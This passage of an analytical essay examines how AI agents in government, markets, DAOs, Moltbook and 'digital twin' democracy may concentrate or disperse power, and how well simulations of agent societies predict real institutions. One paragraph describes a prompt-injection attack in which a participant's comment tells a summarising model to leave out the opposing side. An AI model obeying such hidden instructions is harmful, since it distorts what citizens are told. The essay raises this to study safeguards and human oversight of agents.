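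Even with a good baseline, a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the AI's effect. If single-bidder contracts fell by half in 2028, the cause could be the AI, the central operator or the other reforms Albania is making to join the EU. The operator could isolate the AI's effect by introducing it first in randomly chosen types of purchase. Dispersed power is also different from competition, and measuring it would mean counting how many people can approve or block an award and how often appeals reverse one.

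### Shenzhen's digital employees

Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, introduced 70 "AI employees" in February 2025. They run on a DeepSeek model and, according to Shenzhen Government Online, cover 240 administrative scenarios, including document processing, emergency management and investment promotion. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025) that they correct document formatting with over 95% accuracy. A district official quoted by Sixth Tone says the system can produce a labour arbitration document in one second.

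The systems don't formally make any decisions. Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's data bureau, told China Daily (2025) that AI can't make independent decisions and may produce biased results. Each of the 70 systems therefore has a human "guardian" who monitors it and is accountable for its mistakes.

Whether the guardians keep control depends on their workload. A guardian who needs ten minutes to check an arbitration document can check 48 in an eight-hour day, and the system could draft that many in 48 seconds. The district's figures cover speed and accuracy, but they would be more informative if they also included how many documents each guardian handles and how often guardians reject one.

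Guardians can also catch some problems more easily than others. A guardian can correct a wrong date or a biased recommendation, but works within the same administration as the leaders who direct the system. Suppose the investment assistant, which helps the district choose which companies to attract, were told to favour well-connected firms. Its guardian would need some protection to object, just as a clerk given the same instruction would.

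China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) says the newer version, AI Digital Employee 2.0, uses the open-source agent OpenClaw and is capable of "autonomous decision-making". A year earlier, Gao had denied that AI could do this. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the phrase could mean choosing the next step in a task rather than deciding a resident's case. An official quoted by Shenzhen Government Online says it is meant to relieve front-line staff of long, tedious work. The district could clear this up by listing which steps the agent may complete before its guardian sees them.

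Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, which develops the digital employees, may also gain influence. Government departments across China are reportedly seeking its system, and if they adopt it, many seemingly separate offices could share one company's defaults. The company has published the core architecture, so a department with good engineers could inspect it and run its own version. Departments without such engineers would still depend on the company.

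None of these figures measures whether decisions in Futian have moved to fewer people. The March 2025 China Daily report that quotes Gao also gives before-and-after figures for a public hotline in Liaoning province. Staff used to identify the department responsible for a complaint correctly about 85% of the time, and with DeepSeek the rate is over 95%. More accurate routing is good for residents, but control over the routing is also a kind of power, because whoever configures it could send complaints about a favoured department to an office that won't act on them.

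### Brazil's tender alerts

Alice, a tool from Brazil's federal comptroller, has a more limited use. Vedanta and Kumaraguru cite a 2024 notice in which the comptroller offered it to states and municipalities for identifying tenders with suspected irregularities. Flagging a tender doesn't award or cancel a contract, so officials can ignore Alice's warnings.

Sharing such a tool could spread power, because a small municipality could detect some abuse without hiring a team of specialists. But it also gives the federal office influence over what counts as suspicious everywhere. And if a local auditor receives 500 alerts a year and has time to investigate 20, the choice of which 20 matters more than the alerts. Rosie, the Brazilian software that flags politicians' expenses, reduces this problem by publishing its results, so outsiders can see which warnings nobody pursued.

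The notice is an announcement, not an evaluation. If municipalities started using Alice at different times, researchers could compare those that already had it with those still waiting. They would need to look at how many irregular tenders each group stopped and who decided which alerts to pursue.

### Do better agents make the rich richer?

Agents in markets raise a different worry, that they could widen economic inequality. A wealthy person can pay for a better agent, which wins better deals, and the gains can pay for an even better agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops such agents.

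Tomašev and colleagues expect personal assistants to bargain on their users' behalf. If two users want the same hotel room on the same date, one user's assistant might give it up for a payment it can spend on something that user cares about more, so both users can gain. But assistants may differ in ability, computing power, information and budget. Tomašev and colleagues describe the evidence on unequal assistants as preliminary, and cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable assistants tended to negotiate better deals for their users.

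The study supports one step in the loop. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can bargain far more often than people, which they think could produce an ever-increasing digital divide. Frequency alone wouldn't make an advantage compound, though. Suppose a strong agent gets 51 cents of every euro at stake and a weak one gets 49. After ten one-euro deals the strong agent's owner is 20 cents ahead, and after 10,000 she is 200 euros ahead, but the gains are still split 51 to 49.

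For the advantage to compound, the winner has to reinvest it profitably. Suppose a trader spends a share s of her lead on a better agent each month, and each euro spent this way returns k euros in better deals. A lead of L then becomes

L × (1 + s(k − 1)).

If the lead starts at 1,000 euros and s = 0.1, then with k = 1.5 it grows by 5% a month and reaches about 1,800 euros after a year. With k = 0.8, it shrinks by 2% a month, to about 785 euros after a year. The loop therefore increases the lead only while k is above 1.

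One reason to expect k to fall is that once the trader has the best model on sale, she can't buy a better one, and anyone else who can afford the subscription can use it too. But she can also pay for more computing time and for information her rivals lack, and neither has an obvious limit. So the argument is plausible for some markets and weak for others, and we can't tell which from a result about single negotiations.

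To test this, researchers could give traders unequal budgets and let them keep their winnings and buy agents over 50 rounds. In matched markets, a program would assign agents at random each round. If the wealth gap grew faster where traders bought their own agents, wealth would be compounding through the agents. The Junior High Game comes close, since inequality grew there when the society had no institutions, but its rules made the tokens of the wealthy more powerful. The proposed test would have to show that money buys such an advantage.

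Tomašev and colleagues consider a separate currency for trades between agents, mainly for stability. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, and a separate currency could help stop a crash among agents from spreading. It might also weaken the loop if everyone received the same amount and nobody could buy more. However, they expect people to be able to exchange it for ordinary money under regulation, which could let wealth back into the market.

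If one company supplies the agents on both sides of most negotiations, it gains no matter which side gets the better deal, and a small change to its model could shift many prices at once.

### Votes that people can buy

Some online communities tried to avoid central control before language-model agents existed. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members govern it by voting with tokens on a blockchain. *Slaying the Dragon* explains that a member usually proposes a change, such as a different fee for a lending service, and anyone who holds the DAO's governance tokens can vote yes or no. Most DAOs give each token one vote. The idea became popular in 2020, when financial services such as Compound and Uniswap issued governance tokens and shifted control from their developers towards their users. Other DAOs fund medical research or manage land in virtual worlds.

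This principle gives people influence in proportion to what they own. *Slaying the Dragon* reports that a few people hold most cryptoassets, and it lists concentrated tokens and low participation among the main problems DAOs face. These two problems reinforce each other. A member with 5% of the tokens has little influence if everyone votes, but if the owners of only 8% of the tokens vote, including her, she casts 62.5% of the votes and decides the matter alone.

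The distribution of tokens is an imperfect measure of how concentrated power is, partly because tokens belong to pseudonymous addresses. One person with a hundred addresses looks like a hundred small holders, and an exchange that keeps its customers' tokens at one address looks like a single large holder. A better measure would be the smallest number of independent people who could have decided each past vote.

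The software doesn't always enforce the result of a vote either. Voting on the blockchain itself is secure but expensive, so many DAOs vote on ordinary websites such as Snapshot and record only the outcome. Someone then has to carry out the decision, and could decline to.

Agents could enter this system through delegation. A token holder can let another address cast her votes, and a person doesn't have to control that address. An agent that read every proposal could represent holders who never have time to vote. If this raised participation from 8% to 40% of tokens, the member with 5% would cast 12.5% of the votes instead of 62.5%. But if holders of 30% of the tokens delegated to copies of one agent, those copies would cast three-quarters of the votes at that level of participation.

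*Slaying the Dragon* describes the combination of DAOs and AI as emerging, and warns of weaker human oversight and opaque decisions. Neither outcome in the example is a research finding. But votes on a blockchain leave a public record, so DAOs are among the few institutions where a before-and-after study would be cheap. Researchers could count how many independent voters it took to decide each proposal before and after members began delegating to agents.

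### What the Moltbook numbers can show

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Ruan cites an early analysis that counted over 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, or roughly 12%, were active during the first three weeks, though human platforms also have many inactive accounts.

Ruan presents Moltbook as part of a new social layer in which agents build reputations from their past performance. His foundation sells infrastructure for such a layer. The counts don't support claims about reputation because they can't show which agents received the attention, who could remove posts, or how much people steered what the agents wrote.

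Human steering is the hardest of these to rule out. If one person registers 1,000 agents and instructs them to praise the same post, counting accounts makes that person's opinion look like broad support. The apparent elite would then be one person exercising power through many agents.

A useful study would group the accounts by owner and calculate the share of attention that the top 1% of owners received. It would collect agents' instructions from a sample of owners, to separate posts that a person requested from posts the agents wrote unprompted. It would also need the moderation records, including who ordered each removal. If a few agents still dominated for months once these factors were accounted for, Moltbook would be good evidence of elite closure among agents.

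### Agents that speak for citizens

Augmented democracy uses agents to let people take part in more decisions. In an ordinary election, a voter chooses between candidates' bundles of policies, even if she likes some policies from each. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies "digital twins", agents that learn one person's political preferences and predict her view on policies she hasn't considered.

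The first test used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The 67 policies make 2,211 possible pairs, more than anyone would want to answer. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors trained six language models on some of the answers and checked the models' predictions against answers they had held back.

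The models predicted individual choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. That rule is fairly easy to beat, because it treats everyone on the same side alike. Adding the models' predictions to answers from a sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone.

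This suggests that agents could give people a say on individual policies without taking much of their time. But the researchers worked with answers they had already collected from volunteers, no government acted on the predictions, and no one gained or lost a vote.

If a government did use digital twins, their shared errors would matter more than their average accuracy. Suppose a million twins vote on a policy and each has a 1% chance of voting against its owner's wishes. If the errors are random and equally likely to go in either direction, they mostly cancel out and typically shift the result by around 100 votes. If the twins share a model that leans one way, and all the errors go in that direction, the result shifts by about 10,000 votes, even though the twins are just as accurate.

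Outsiders could also manipulate the process through "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions to a language model inside ordinary text. For example, a participant could write a comment that instructs the model summarising the discussion to leave out the opposing side. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 deliberation in the United Kingdom to study how the success of such attacks depends on the balance of opinions and the rhetoric used, and found that training models to reason made them more resistant. This training helps against participants, but it wouldn't restrain an organiser who writes the model's instructions. Citizens would still need the right to see how their twin had voted and to change its vote before the count.

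### Decisions that the law keeps for people

Albania's court takes the view that legal powers stay with officials whatever tools they use. Other laws, such as California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing, reserve particular decisions for people. Such a ban keeps someone in the process whom an employee can confront and who could refuse to carry out the dismissal. It leaves open how much that person has to do, because a manager who approves an AI system's list of dismissals has also taken part in the decision.

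The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how an institution uses a system. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, people must be able to oversee the system and override its output. DW overstates this when it says that a human decision-maker must review and sign off every algorithm that influences public administration. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits, so the Act would cover an agency like the one in our example. The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Albania, which has promised to align its laws with the EU's, may therefore use AI in its tenders before the duties apply anywhere.

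Human review sometimes works, as it did when Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud system, but people who spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets had hardly any chance to disagree. A low rate of reversals doesn't show whether reviewers are checking carefully. If the guardians in an office approve all 5,000 of an agent's recommendations in a year, the agent may be excellent or the guardians may have stopped reading. An auditor could find out by secretly adding 50 clearly mistaken recommendations and stopping any that are approved before they affect anyone. Guardians who catch 45 of the mistakes are still making decisions, but if they catch only five, the agent is making most of the decisions, even if the guardians are legally responsible for them.

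## How far results from simulated societies apply to real institutions

Few real institutions give agents much authority yet, so most of the evidence about how agents use power comes from simulations. These results may not apply to real institutions if the simulated agents behave differently from whoever will hold the real offices, or if the simulated rules differ from the real ones. Researchers usually pay more attention to the agents than to the rules.

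### One market, five sets of rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much the rules matter by changing only how the agents traded. Language models played four buyers and four sellers, who could each trade one item per period. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome was three trades, with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. The values, costs and payoff instructions stayed the same throughout.

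In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices that buyers can accept or reject, and in a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices and sellers respond. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

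The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
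| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Average results differ by up to 32 percentage points between the five rules and by up to 24 points between the models, so the rules mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers named them. Someone who had run only one of these markets might have concluded that agents favour buyers or that they favour sellers, depending on which market it was.

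Gemini looks like the best trader in the call market and the worst in the continuous double auction, which weakens general claims about what agents are like. But Chupilkin's experiment supports claims about institutional design, because only the rules changed between markets. Chupilkin ran ten markets for each combination of model and rule, so the results don't depend on a single run, unlike those from the Emergence World towns.

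Some of the effect, though, comes from random pairing, which sometimes matches a buyer who would pay 50 with a seller whose cost is 85. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, the average gain would be about 101, or 84% of the maximum. Gemini's 81% is almost as good as bilateral bargaining allows, while Claude missed most of what it could have gained. Running the same rules with very simple programs as traders would show how much of a result depends on language models.

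A rule that helps one model can hurt another. Moving from bilateral bargaining to the continuous double auction raised Claude's result from 33% to 81% and lowered Gemini's from 81% to 35%. The call market produced the best results for three of the four models, which makes it a safer recommendation. However, Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) warns that the order in which agents act, what they can see and how the environment changes may affect group outcomes more than what the agents say to one another. Researchers who study power should therefore report these rules and vary them. A finding that incumbents always win would be much more convincing if it held under both a plurality vote and a runoff.

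### Agents compared with people

If groups of agents behaved like groups of people, we could use what we know about human institutions to predict what agents will do, and what we know about agents to predict what human institutions will do. On average, groups of agents often do behave like groups of people. According to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), large replication studies found that experimental treatments have very similar effects on simulated and real people.

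LLM agents can match people's average behaviour while behaving differently as individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models as players. The players sit on a network and decide in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Cooperation among the people fell at first and then levelled off. Llama 4 reproduced this pattern best, which is why the researchers chose it for the detailed comparison.

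On a grid of 625 players, the agents varied less from one another than people did. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while the agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7. On another network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the agents varied almost as much as people, but they still reacted differently to their neighbours' choices. Similarly, GPT-4o's kings in SovSim resembled human ones, but for a different reason.

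*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that the narrower spread may not matter if the average is right and researchers only want the broad pattern. But it often matters for questions about power. Whether an improper order leaks can depend on the one official in a hundred who is unusually stubborn, so a simulation with too few unusual agents could make an institution look more obedient than it is.

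Agents also seem worse than people at settling into different roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) used a game in which each player picks a number and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and sometimes by how much. When the sum was 10 too low, human groups typically added about 8, while agents added about 14 and overshot. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which made the task easier for the others. No agent did this. Human groups also improved more reliably with practice. But some DeepSeek groups solved the game faster than people.

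*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) studied 33,299 chatbots in an artificial online society and found that they formed communities around a shared language. Among the 17,746 bots that mainly used English, communities formed around similar content. People also tend to associate with others like themselves, but this similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same. A bot that replies to a post about football will write about football, whether or not it prefers similar company.

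De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed eight months of activity by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook, which allows a comparison with human platforms outside the laboratory. As on human platforms, a few posts attract most of the discussion, and interest in a post fades at a similar rate. However, a post with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

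Activity is also more concentrated on Moltbook than on Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics during Moltbook's first two weeks. The most active 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the content on Moltbook and 13.5% on Reddit. These shares don't measure power, and a new platform may attract unusually active accounts.

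Words expressing anger made up about 80% less of the agents' text than of human users' text, which fits the impression that agents are more agreeable than people. But the agents weren't more uniform than people in every way. Their writing styles were easier to tell apart, partly because a few very active agents wrote in distinctive ways.

How much people cooperate also depends on which group they think the others belong to. Seyedin and colleagues told agents that their opponents were human, AI, mixed or unknown, and five of the six models cooperated about equally in every case. But these five cooperated 96% to 100% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

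### Four threats to validity

Even a carefully controlled simulation can produce a result that its designers built in without noticing. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies of agent societies and reports that 91% failed to meet at least one of six conditions for drawing conclusions about human behaviour. Four problems that it examines, or that its own methods illustrate, are especially relevant to power.

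A simulation's result can come from the personas its agents are given. In a 2024 simulation of fake news by Liu and others, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When researchers auditing the simulation removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. A persona's effect can also be less obvious. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), agents with "communitarian" personas earned far fewer points than communitarian people did, perhaps because the descriptions exaggerated their concern for others.

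To check for this, researchers can remove every instruction the simulation can run without, see whether the result still appears, and then try the opposite instruction. The stripped-down version provides a baseline, though not an entirely neutral one. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that "default prompts are not blank prompts".

Copies of one model may vote alike. Suppose 90 of 100 copies vote to dismiss an auditor. If the average correlation between two agents' votes is ρ, then N votes carry about as much information as

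N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 100 votes are worth only about three. Researchers can estimate ρ by having the agents vote privately on many proposals, and they can repeat the experiment with several models. Merely varying the agents' settings may not be enough, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found similar results when they randomised how unpredictable each agent's answers were. A mixed group may not solve the problem either. In the number game, groups that combined several models still changed their guesses far more often than people did.

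Model judges may share the actors' biases. If press agents deflect questions about the benefits agency's error rate, a judge that would have done the same might rate their answers as tactful. The audit's own results varied widely with the judge. Six models looked for instructions that steered agents towards the expected result. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% of the studies and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%, so the audit's overall figure of 51% is quite uncertain. In a sample that people also checked, the judges' agreement with them averaged 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

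These figures show that judges make mistakes, but not that they favour models like themselves. Researchers could test for favouritism by having several models judge one another's transcripts, with the names removed, and checking whether each model is more lenient towards its own transcripts. They should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts. Where possible, they should count recorded votes, payments and blocked messages rather than rely on a judge.

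Finally, a prompt can reveal the expected result to the agents. In the audit, six recent models identified what a study was testing in 65% of cases. One of the studies tested whether agents follow the theory that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. With the original prompts, which stated who liked whom, 61% of groups of three ended in a pattern that the theory predicts, compared with only 34% when agents had to work out these relationships through conversation. Agents given the original prompts often mentioned the theory in their reasoning.

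Researchers can check whether a model recognises an experiment by showing the prompt to a fresh copy and asking what the experiment is about. If it guesses correctly, they can disguise the purpose and run the experiment again. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices "green" and "brown" to disguise the purpose of their experiment. Of the studies of public goods and common pools that the audit could assess, only 11% were hard for the models to recognise, compared with 88% of open-ended societies. The small games that best isolate the effect of one rule are therefore also the easiest for a model to recognise.

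Some results persist under better controls. The audit repeated a simulation in which new agents choose friends, but hid how many friends everyone already had. A few agents still collected far more friends than most. With only 300 agents, this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that unequal attention doesn't depend entirely on showing agents who is popular.

### When agents are the staff

Defenders of agent simulations have a good reply to many of these objections. If a future institution will run on language-model agents, a simulation tests the kind of agents the institution will use rather than substitutes for people. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should study agents as subjects in their own right, by observing what they do in particular settings. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of machine collectives from its conditions.

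On this view, some apparent flaws are useful findings. If the benefits agency plans to use 100 copies of one model, a test should use 100 copies too. If they all vote the same way, the agency needs to know that. If the director will instruct agents to protect the agency's reputation, the test should include that instruction.

The reply doesn't help with biased judges, and a model that recognises a famous game may behave differently when it handles actual claims. The test also has to resemble the real agency closely, with the same version of the model, the same tools and memory, and the agency's own rules for voting and appeals. An update from the supplier could make the results out of date. The best test would probably run the agents alongside the existing staff for several months, on real cases and planted disputes, without acting on the agents' decisions.

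We can misjudge who is in control even in a live society of agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents.

The defenders' reply therefore applies best to the power agents hold over one another. A simulation can show whether a supervising agent blocks criticism and whether the agents below it can vote it out.

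Simulated societies cover only part of the power that people hold through agents. Researchers can test whether agents obey a director's improper order, but not whether a real director would give it, or whether courts, voters and her remaining human staff would stop her. Volunteers could play the director, but they wouldn't face her career or legal risks.

The reply also leaves out most of the power of suppliers. Running the same agency on two companies' models could show how much the models' default settings change its decisions, but not whether a company would change those settings under commercial or political pressure, or whether the agency could afford to switch suppliers. Answering those questions would require evidence from contracts, prices and what suppliers did in past disputes.
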